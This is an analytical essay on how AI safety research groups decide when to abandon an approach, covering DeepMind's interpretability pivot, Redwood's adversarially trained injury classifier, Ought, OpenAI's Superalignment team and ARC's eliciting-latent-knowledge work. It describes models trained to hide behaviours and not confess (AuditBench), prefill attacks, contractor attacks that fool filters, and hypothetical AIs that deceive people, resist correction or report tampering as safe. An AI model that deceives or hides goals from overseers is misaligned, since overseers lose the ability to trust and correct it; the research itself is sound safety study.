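Google DeepMind listed two premises that its position depends on: that the main priority is for AGI to go well, and that the work should pay off within about ten years, with special weight on the next two to five.

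Neither assumption is load-bearing in the sense used in assumption-based planning, since most of the plan would stand without it. The team wrote that it would follow roughly the same approach if it had different goals, and that tight feedback loops would still matter if AGI were 20 years away. The plan would lose some of its urgency.

The plan depends more on two other beliefs. The team thinks long-term progress can usually be broken into shorter steps, so research with regular feedback advances faster for the same effort. It also expects that, if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble current language models. If they don't, success on today's models may reveal little about how to make those systems safe. The team discussed this possibility only in an appendix of objections, where it replied that nearly all empirical safety research would suffer as well. That is a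 fair point in a comparison with other research agendas, but it doesn't make the assumption any safer, and it means many groups would be wrong at the same time. The team did not name an event that would show either belief to be failing.

### Two weeks and one extension

The pivot did produce some stopping rules. They apply to exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity instead of starting from a task:

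1. Fix the length of the exploration before it begins. The team aims for good evidence within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no signs of life.
2. When the time is up, look for a proxy task that can confirm the insight.
3. If there is still no such task after a genuine effort, stop and move on to another approach or project.
4. To continue without one, set a time limit on the extension too, and extend only once.

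These are stopping rules, but for projects that last weeks, whereas an agenda lasts years. The team was happy for someone to drop an approach after two weeks and try another one on the same problem. A researcher could follow the rule every two weeks and still spend five years on an agenda that leads nowhere. The closest thing to a limit on this is the advice to consider more focused work after "several rounds" without a validated result.

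The team also softened the rules later in the same document. In reply to the objection that great discoveries take patience, it wrote that readers could treat the limit as a check-in after two weeks and carry on if they still had ideas or saw progress, provided they made a conscious decision to do so. Researchers nearly always still have ideas, so the advice to discuss the decision with somebody outside the project is probably a better safeguard than the deadline.

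A further loophole is that researchers may choose the proxy task after they have had the insight. This is reasonable when they are exploring, because they cannot design a test for something they have not yet found. In one project that the team supervised, two researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back on an earlier step. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right points. They then designed a test in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model occasionally signalled it to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers chose the task after the insight but before they knew the result, so the test could have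 failed.

A group may try several tasks and count only the one that works. Suppose an insight is worthless but has a 10% chance of succeeding on any one task by luck. With five independent tasks, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and with ten it is about 65%. The team set no limit on the number of attempts and did not ask anyone to report failures, so a group that can keep thinking of new tasks will seldom have to stop.

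The team saw part of this problem. It required evidence that does not depend purely on interpretability concepts, so that a change in the model's behaviour counts for more than a latent that looks meaningful. It also acknowledged many ways to cheat on a task such as changing whether a model says "I don't know". Even so, its rule might not have stopped its own SAE research in April 2024. An enthusiast could have chosen steering GPT-2 XL towards anger, which succeeded, as the proxy task and ignored the poor result on weddings. Setting a limit on the number of tests along with the deadline would make the rule much stricter.

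### Jack Lindsey's approach

Jack Lindsey leads a five-person team at Anthropic that does similar work with fewer restrictions. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of concentrating on them. His team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries every available tool until it understands what is going on. Aiming at the final result could spoil it as evidence, because a researcher who searched for the intervention that made a model behave worst would learn little from finding it.

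One project that he supervised began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a definite goal, and eventually noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This gave them a task with a clear result, testing whether holding the model at a high value in this direction made it harder to manipulate without reducing its capabilities. Google DeepMind conceded that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. Its own rules would have given the project two weeks and a two-week extension, so the time would have run out after four weeks.

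The DeepMind team thought Lindsey's team could be less strict because it has unusually good research taste and is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is a lot to find. Outsiders can verify that a team has early access to models, but taste is harder to use as a condition for an exemption because it becomes clear mainly in retrospect and most researchers think they have it.

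### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), published on 5 December 2025, OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao defended the goal that DeepMind had given up. He was speaking for himself, not his team. He compared behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, where each attempt gives a little information and the overall picture can mislead. He compared understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can reveal many false assumptions at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were only pretending to be aligned.

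Gao's second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should want knowledge that carries over. If they understand why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working, and they are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Someone who gets broken software to run by switching settings at random can't tell when it will break again. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly stop working at some point, and that their supporters are just hoping the methods last long enough.

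He also rejected the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback, and proposed two kinds of metric. For feature quality, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. For circuit faithfulness, they identify the part of the network they think produces a behaviour and test whether it is necessary and sufficient. As evidence of progress, Gao cited a well-known circuit from 2022 that contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained the models it studied from scratch to be easier to interpret, and Gao could only guess that the technique would extend to existing models.

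These metrics address part of DeepMind's complaint, because they test explanations and not just reconstruction. They are less useful for deciding when to stop. Gao said the strongest metrics give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so they cannot distinguish an agenda that needs more time from one that will never work. He suggested that the field could reach a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, but gave no date. He accepted that full understanding might be impossible but thought the potential benefit justified the risk.

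A sceptic in the comments asked what "full understanding" could mean, given that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even someone answering one question at a time must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. And if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do, it is unclear why the work counts as ambitious. The sceptic still wanted it to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to carry over to very different systems. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic tools are limited. If developers train against a warning signal, they teach the model to hide whatever triggers it, whereas deeper understanding might let them correct the cause.

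Both programmes depend on results carrying over from one kind of model to another. DeepMind needs methods that work on today's frontier models to work on later ones, and Gao needs lessons from small, specially trained models to help with large ordinary ones. DeepMind distrusts generalising from small models to large ones, and holds work on toy models to a higher standard because their quirks may not generalise. Neither side has much direct evidence yet that its results will carry over. Gao's argument about the future is strongest if future systems share mechanisms with small ones even when they behave differently.

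### Discoveries nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to any planning of research around its expected impact. In a comment on the DeepMind post, he argued that for the most important breakthroughs it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change (an account of how the work will lead to the desired outcome) in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years.

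David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a related argument at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells how Galileo improved the new spyglass and impressed the Venetian Senate by showing them distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the great questions of astronomy for years, and Bau agreed. The story also gives some support to the pragmatic side, because glassmakers had developed the lenses for spectacles and the senators could confirm what the telescope showed them by waiting for the ships to arrive.

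Newton, Darwin and Galileo are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries. To estimate how often curiosity does so, one would also need to count the people who followed theirs for a lifetime and found nothing. Ngo's argument could hold even with a low success rate if the rare successes are valuable enough, and the Google DeepMind team accepted that they might be. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needs. The team replied that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that working out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with one.

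In their longer exchange, Ngo and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed mainly about a different question, the value of partial improvements. Shah thought that most progress comes from many such improvements, and that they could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo thought that such work helps only if people get lucky, and that it can easily do harm. He wanted research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. Anyone who shares his view has reason to reject DeepMind's pivot even if all its proxy tasks go well.

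### When the proxy becomes the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Google DeepMind raised this problem itself. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly welcomes the pivot, calls Goodhart's law the one risk that runs through the entire framework.

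The team's remedy is to look for ways the task could diverge from the North Star, test on different data, and change the task if it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it makes a bad result on the task a weaker reason to stop. A team that replaces its proxy task after a bad result may have learned that the task was flawed, or may not want to accept the result. An outsider will struggle to tell which.

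A task can also lose its value because models change. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the first few words of a model's answer and lets the model continue, which often makes current models reveal things they would otherwise hide. One commenter expected this to work less well as models become more aware of such attacks, and suggested testing it on models that researchers have trained to know about them. DeepMind considers such artificial models useful for narrow questions but thinks real models are better proxies where they are available.

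A more basic worry is that proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. Studying a model's internals usually takes more work than prompting it. If both approaches are judged on the same task, researchers will continue only the interpretability projects that beat the easier methods, even though a losing project might have revealed more about how the model works. Ngo thought something similar had happened in AI research as a whole, with researchers setting aside their attempts to understand cognition to pursue clearer metrics. But Gao used the same history to argue that imperfect metrics can drive very fast progress. Pursuing those metrics did produce powerful systems, though ones that nobody understands.

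Google DeepMind answered that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. The team argued that the task can test any falsifiable prediction that follows from the researchers' explanation, and that projects aimed at understanding have less need to beat a baseline. But it also wrote that most safety-relevant contributions from interpretability are about methods, and that comparing these with baselines is crucial. By that account, most of the field's useful work would have to compete with baselines, as critics fear.

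*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (18 December 2025) proposes combining the two programmes. Researchers would train an AI assistant to turn a model's activations into a short list of concepts that people can read, and to predict the model's behaviour from that list. The prediction task supplies the feedback that DeepMind wants, and the assistant has to learn something close to the full understanding that Gao wants, though how much of it reaches people depends on the list.

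### Sparse autoencoders after March 2025

Later research has supported the team's low opinion of its old metrics. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from known features, using 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 of these features. They then trained four current types of SAE on the data, giving each one exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions of the data, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

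All four types produced reconstructions that explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In the simpler version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three found almost none. The experiment shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee finding the right features, though the percentages may not apply to language models, whose features are unlikely to be random and independent as these were.

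Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions with some parts restricted to random values. The ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the restricted ones scored 0.87. The respective scores were 0.72 and 0.69 for detecting a concept from a few latents, and 0.72 and 0.73 for editing facts.

The baseline that came closest to the trained SAEs was not very random, however, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. That leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, and the score for editing facts dropped clearly for another. But even completely frozen directions could match a trained SAE at detecting a concept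 from a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their paper came eleven months after DeepMind's decision, so it cannot have been one of the reasons for it, but it helps explain why the team had learned so little from a year of improving scores.

DeepMind still recommended SAEs for discovering something unexpected, and model audits test that use. The team cited an earlier exercise in which researchers had used SAEs to find a model's hidden goal, but warned that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search through suspicious training documents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An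 AI agent then investigated each model, with one additional tool at a time, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many different texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs brought "little benefit on any target model type". Sam Marks, who had disputed much of DeepMind's reasoning about SAEs, was one of the researchers. The result counts against SAEs as a discovery tool, but the agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and saw only the latents active on 50 generic prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can find the right evidence without the agent using it, so a skilled person might do better.

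Google DeepMind continued to release SAEs for others to use. On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the team explained its pivot, the company released SAEs and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. According to the company's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The company said it believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

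The release of Gemma Scope 2 does not contradict the March decision. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team repeated that fundamental research on SAEs remained a low priority and said it hoped the tools would be useful to the community. *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), explains the release as a response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. The team trained the new SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka loss, an improvement it had called hopeful in March, but did not claim to have met either of its conditions for returning to SAE research. Still, a project of this size shows how little outsiders can learn from the word "deprioritise" about where a team's effort is going. Decode Research released the next set, for Gemma 4, in May 2026, according to Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing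 SAE features.

### Did other groups follow?

Pragmatic interpretability was a minority approach when DeepMind announced its pivot. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on it. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, it estimated 100 to 200 for reverse engineering and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which includes SAEs. It listed 44 publications under sparse coding, in the same year as DeepMind's negative results. These numbers are rough because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and the categories overlap. They also date from about two weeks after the announcement, too early to show any response to it.

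The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *AuditBench* follows the pragmatic model closely. It judges every tool by whether it helps to find a known answer, and it compares methods that read a model's internals with methods that do not. But Lindsey's team at Anthropic was already working in a similar way before December 2025, and DeepMind credited several researchers elsewhere with making the same arguments earlier. Work on ambitious interpretability has also continued, and by June 2026 its researchers had held a workshop on what the field could learn from statistical physics. Research on SAEs continues too, although some of it is now about how to tell a good SAE from a bad one. Korznikov and Galichin proposed a new type of SAE in 2025, a few months before they published their sanity checks.

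Counting public announcements would probably miss many groups that changed course. One commenter who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years thanked Nanda for explaining his decision, because "Most people pivot quietly."

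## Projects that named a target before they began

Groups that announce a goal at the outset are easier to judge than those that change course quietly, because outsiders can compare the goal with the outcome. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, set out in 2018 to learn whether people who each see only a small part of a hard question can answer it together. Its experiments were inconclusive. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, said in 2021 that it wanted a story-writing system that never described an injury, but it fell well short of that goal. In July 2023 OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, then dissolved the team after ten months.

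### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood started its project in August 2021 as a small version of a more serious problem. A developer may one day have a powerful model that must never do a certain thing, such as deceive its creators. If the developer's only reliable way of checking outputs for that behavior were slow, they would want a fast filter that never let such an output through. Redwood used fan fiction, and physical injury to a character stood in for the forbidden behavior. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one, and a classifier estimated how likely the new sentence was to involve an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and tried again.

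*Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) set out two requirements about seven weeks into the work. The classifier should be so good that nobody could find a prompt with a "noticeable probability" of producing an injury. The filter should also not make the stories worse, so people comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences should prefer the filtered ones about half the time. The team planned to offer a bounty to anyone who could produce an unsafe output, once it no longer knew of any itself.

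The target did not include a number. Shlegeris was unsure how seriously to take the word "never", and thought the goal might be a level of reliability that the team could reach only by doing something new. He did not count a failure as egregious if the story generator itself had not understood that someone was hurt, though he was unsure about this too. He did not say what the team would do if it missed the target.

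The training went as follows:

1. Contractors labelled 166,210 passages, about 10% of which introduced an injury, and the team trained a first classifier on them. If a contractor was unsure, the passage counted as an injury.
2. Other contractors tried to fool the classifier by writing passages that described an injury but received a score below 5%. This added 1,492 passages to the training data.
3. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. The team kept paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe and had people label them, which added 12,514.
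4. Contractors attacked again with a software tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much they would lower it. This added 4,904.

After each round of attacks, the team trained a new classifier on all the kinds of data collected so far.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) then set the filter to reject any sentence that scored above roughly 0.2%. This threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but raters still preferred the filtered text 49% of the time, so the filter met the quality requirement.

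To measure reliability, the team labelled 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first classifier, trained without any attacks, missed two of them. The final classifier also missed two, and one intermediate version missed three. The low failure rate therefore came from the strict threshold, not from adversarial training. The test was also too small to detect a modest improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, and halving the rate would have reduced the expected count from two to one.

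Adversarial training made more difference when people were trying to find failures. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Classifier trained on all three kinds of attack | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The goal was that nobody could find a failure. Training roughly doubled the time it took to find one either way, but a contractor could still do so in under an hour.

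The failures that contractors found in the final classifier tended to be milder. The worst of ten sampled passages that got past the first classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final one only hinted that somebody's father had died earlier. This was partly because Redwood had asked contractors to get the score as low as possible, which rewarded borderline cases. A researcher on the team who used the tool to look for a blatant failure took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter.

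The blog post that first announced the results was more upbeat, reporting that the tool cut the effort of finding failures by a factor of about 1,000 compared with sampling text at random. A reader objected that people without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. The measurements in the table came from the follow-up experiment, in which the tool made contractors less than twice as fast.

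In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler published a correction on the team's behalf, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team thought the tone of its first post had been too positive, and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It added a notice to the original post. The system still failed on randomly sampled text, and adversarial training had neither reduced the rate of these failures nor eliminated the blatant ones.

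The team did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails, because its choices could explain the result. The classifiers were small and had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, they classified more than 99% of the held-out attacks made with the tool as safe, although most described injuries. The team had retrained the model only once during the last round of attacks, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. The task mixed up two kinds of failure, because a model could miss an injury simply by misunderstanding the sentence. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would not learn much about alignment from that.

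These explanations are plausible, and the result on held-out attacks supports the first. But the team offered them after the failure and had not said beforehand what a fair trial of adversarial training would require. When a reader asked why the team did not fix the problems and continue, it replied that this would mean almost starting over and that it could learn faster from simpler tasks. It still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches.

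Redwood later moved its main effort to interpretability, and then to safeguards meant to work even if the AI model cannot be trusted. Filters trained on attacks are now in commercial use. Anthropic, for example, has run classifiers on its strongest models since May 2025 to block help with certain weapons, though they are meant to make misuse much harder, not to stop every attack.

### Ought and factored cognition

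If an AI system's answers become too complex for anyone to check, people might still be able to supervise it by breaking the work into steps that are each simple enough to check. Several alignment proposals, including some forms of debate, take this approach and assume that a group can do complex intellectual work even if each member sees only a small piece and knows little about the whole. Ought called research on whether this is possible "factored cognition". The proposals depend on this assumption because developers would have a strong incentive to train AI some other way if work done in small pieces turned out much worse.

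Language models could not yet reason well enough in 2018, so Ought tested the idea on people. In July, Ought (2018) wrote that it had not yet done any serious experiments. It planned a trial with about five participants to get evidence, with little effort, on how much harder a problem becomes when each person actually sees only part of it.

That autumn Ought ran a larger experiment, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical problems in relay. Each had ten minutes before handing over notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem started, while Ought thought one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. On one problem, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 people. Ought concluded only that the relay was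 probably less efficient for beginners, who might improve if they found better ways to divide the work.

For its other experiments, Ought built software that divided a problem into a tree of smaller questions. In December 2018, Ought described how fully informed users, called oracles, answered the questions that were obviously easy to break down, so participants could spend their time on the parts most likely to show that the idea does not work.

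At first, participants had to produce an answer by breaking down the task. In March 2019 Ought switched to having them break down the task of evaluating answers that others had produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explained that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

The new experiments were a game in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. After each question, another judge had to choose between the two experts' replies in the same way, and this continued until a judge decided without asking another question. Nobody could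 invent a quotation, so every argument eventually rested on the real text.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Participants found some useful tactics, but many worked only because of this game's rules, and Ought decided to have its own staff develop the strategies instead. The trees also became very large again. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, without producing an answer to the original question. In October 2019 Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

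Ought's last experiment of this kind was simpler and easier to score. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each one that was either very likely true or very likely false (Ought, 2020). The expert then built an argument for the claim from quotations, or from subclaims supported by quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimates for any step were too low, the method rejected the claim.

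| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose how to combine the estimates and where to set the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each row. With two of the other settings it tried, accuracy in the last row fell to 0.59 and 0.55, not much better than guessing. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the analysis exploratory and the method brittle. It also could not tell whether adding subclaims had helped. That comparison matters most for the assumption, because harder questions would need many more levels.

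One of the mistakes shows why small pieces of a text can mislead. An expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and supported this with quotations calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, partly by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but this information was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Ought hoped that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but it had not tried either.

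Ought had already ended these experiments in late 2019, although the January report still described ambitious next steps. Evans (2020) announced the results in a post titled *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, later asked in the comments what had become of the planned experiments and what this implied about factored cognition.

Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, gave a partial explanation. When an experiment failed, the team had found it hard to tell whether it had picked a bad task or whether the problem was breaking down the work. It had tried music reviews, film reviews and mathematics without any clear reason to prefer one. A researcher who followed the work had also noticed that Ought chose experiments whose success would support a case for safety, not ones whose failure would refute the assumption.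 Even when such an experiment goes badly, a group may have little reason to stop.

Ought then turned to building a product, Elicit, which at first helped people make forecasts and later became an assistant for finding and summarising research papers. The release of GPT-3 in June 2020 had made this possible, since a language model could now do some of the work Ought had previously given to people. In October 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* still listed factored cognition among several "yet unproven" approaches. Ought's *Elicit*, a progress report from 2022, describes the aim as training models by supervising how they reason rather than only the outcome. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Elicit might first check whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo, then whether the study used one.

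About 10,000 people a month were using Elicit by August 2022, which showed that the tool was useful but not that breaking down questions was the reason. Ought acknowledged that using a larger model might sometimes be the best way to solve a product problem. It also released a library and tutorial for factored cognition with language models, so it had not abandoned the idea. Elicit later became a separate company with $9 million in venture funding, according to MapQuest's listing for Ought.

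By 2026, AI systems commonly divided a long task among several copies of a model. Developers mostly do this to get more work done, rather than limiting what each copy sees so that people can check every step. They also train their reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, the approach Ought hoped to replace.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*, the team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to align much more capable systems. The team expected to solve the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had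 already secured.

The plan assumed that people could align an AI researcher of roughly human ability and confirm that they had succeeded. Leike said in an interview soon after the announcement that neither he nor anyone else knew how to align a vastly smarter system. He thought aligning the next generation of models would be much easier, and that those models could then help align the generation after that.

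The team's best-known study, published in December 2023, tested part of this assumption. It examined weak-to-strong generalisation, using a weak model supervising a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A model of about GPT-2's ability labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, its performance on language tasks came close to GPT-3.5's level. Simple training on the weak labels recovered much less of GPT-4's ability, and the method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers warned that existing training based on human feedback might not scale to superhuman models without further work.

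Mixed results were to be expected five months into a four-year programme, and these did not suggest that the plan was hopeless. The deadline was July 2027, and the team did not last long enough to meet or miss it.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and the reasons they gave had little to do with research results. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members into its wider research efforts.

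Fortune (2024) supported Leike's complaint about computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that the team had never received anything close to 20% and had to rely on a much smaller share of OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. The sources were anonymous and may have sympathised with the team, but their accounts agreed with each other and with what Leike had written under his own name.

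OpenAI had also never made clear how to calculate the 20%. One of Fortune's sources said the team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The first reading would give the team four times as much compute in total as the second. Almost any allocation in the early years fit some version of the promise, so a low one could not clearly show that the company had broken it.

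Leike joined Anthropic in the same month to continue working on the same problems, including weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Others stayed at OpenAI, including Leo Gao, who had co-authored the weak-to-strong study and later defended ambitious interpretability.

### A missed target, a lost belief or lost support

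How strongly a project's end counts against the idea behind it depends on why the project ended.

The more likely an attempt was to succeed if its assumption were true, the more a missed target counts against that assumption. Suppose an observer gives adversarial training a 50% chance of being able to meet Redwood's goal. If a first attempt with small models would succeed only 20% of the time even when the method is sound, a failure lowers the observer's estimate to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. If a careful attempt would succeed 80% of the time, a failure lowers it to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Redwood could miss its target badly and still reasonably believe in the method. It also helps to estimate an attempt's chances beforehand, because a team that has just failed has an incentive to say the odds were always poor.

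A group can also lose faith in an assumption without missing a definite target, as MIRI did when slow progress changed its view of its own research. Neither Redwood nor Ought publicly gave up its main assumption. Ought did give up smaller ones, such as the belief that players would discover good strategies by themselves, and it reported fairly precisely which observations changed its mind. It was much less clear about factored cognition as a whole, partly because its experiments could not distinguish the effects of the idea from those of the choice of task.

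The end of the Superalignment team shows that its research plan depended on a vulnerable assumption, that institutional support would continue. It is almost no evidence about whether the plan was otherwise sound. The team could have set a signpost for this assumption. For example, OpenAI could have expressed its compute promise in chip-hours per quarter, and the team's leaders could have announced that they would report publicly if the company delivered less than half of that amount two quarters in a row. OpenAI could still have broken its promise, but outsiders would have learned of the shortfall while the team still existed.

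None of the three cases qualifies as *rule set in advance*, though Redwood's comes closest. Its experiment fits only loosely under *test set in advance*, because Redwood had published a goal and a way of checking it but no numerical threshold or firm prediction. The public record is better for this experiment than for DeepMind's test of SAEs, since Redwood published its goal a year before its correction. Redwood's decision to end the project was *judged afterwards*, as was Ought's decision to end its experiments with people, which Ought explained most fully more than two years later.

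The Superalignment team also belongs under *judged afterwards*, since nobody had stated conditions for closing it. Its four-year deadline was not a stopping rule, because OpenAI had not said what it would do if the problem was still unsolved in July 2027.

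## Counterexamples as a stopping rule in theoretical work

Redwood, Ought and OpenAI all started without saying which result would make them stop. Theorists can write a stopping rule more easily, because one counterexample refutes a general claim. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the rule he works by in *My research methodology* (2021). He rejects a training method as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, and then looks for a different method. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding one for which he could tell no such story.

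### The builder and the breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the method as a game between two roles, though one researcher can play both:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the strategy might fail, including how the AI works internally.
3. The builder says what the AI ought to learn in that situation.
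4. The breaker describes something bad that the AI could learn instead.
5. The builder can reply that the story contradicts itself, or that training would not turn out that way. If the reply succeeds, the breaker needs a new story. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker only has to show that the failure is consistent with what people know about the world, not that it is likely. A strategy also fails if it needs far more computing power than training an ordinary, unsafe model.

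The builder sometimes wins step 5. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicted the world by simulating it atom by atom, in terms that no human could connect to everyday objects. He then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. But he fixed the story by having the AI use a coarser model that was still alien to people, so he went back to looking for a better method.

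This is the clearest case here of a *rule set in advance*. The group has said what will count against a strategy, and what will happen next, before anyone proposes one. The main weakness is the word "plausible", which leaves some room for argument.

### The diamond in the vault

In a report published in December 2021, ARC applied the method to the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows, which ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The report's example is an imaginary vault that protects a diamond with a camera and many devices too complicated for people to operate. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

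Some plans will look good only because somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict what the camera would show, the AI must have represented the tampering somehow. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

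At least two kinds of reporter would get all these cases right. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They agree during training because people judge the easy cases correctly. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Training may produce either one, and if the people who label the data make mistakes, it will favour the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

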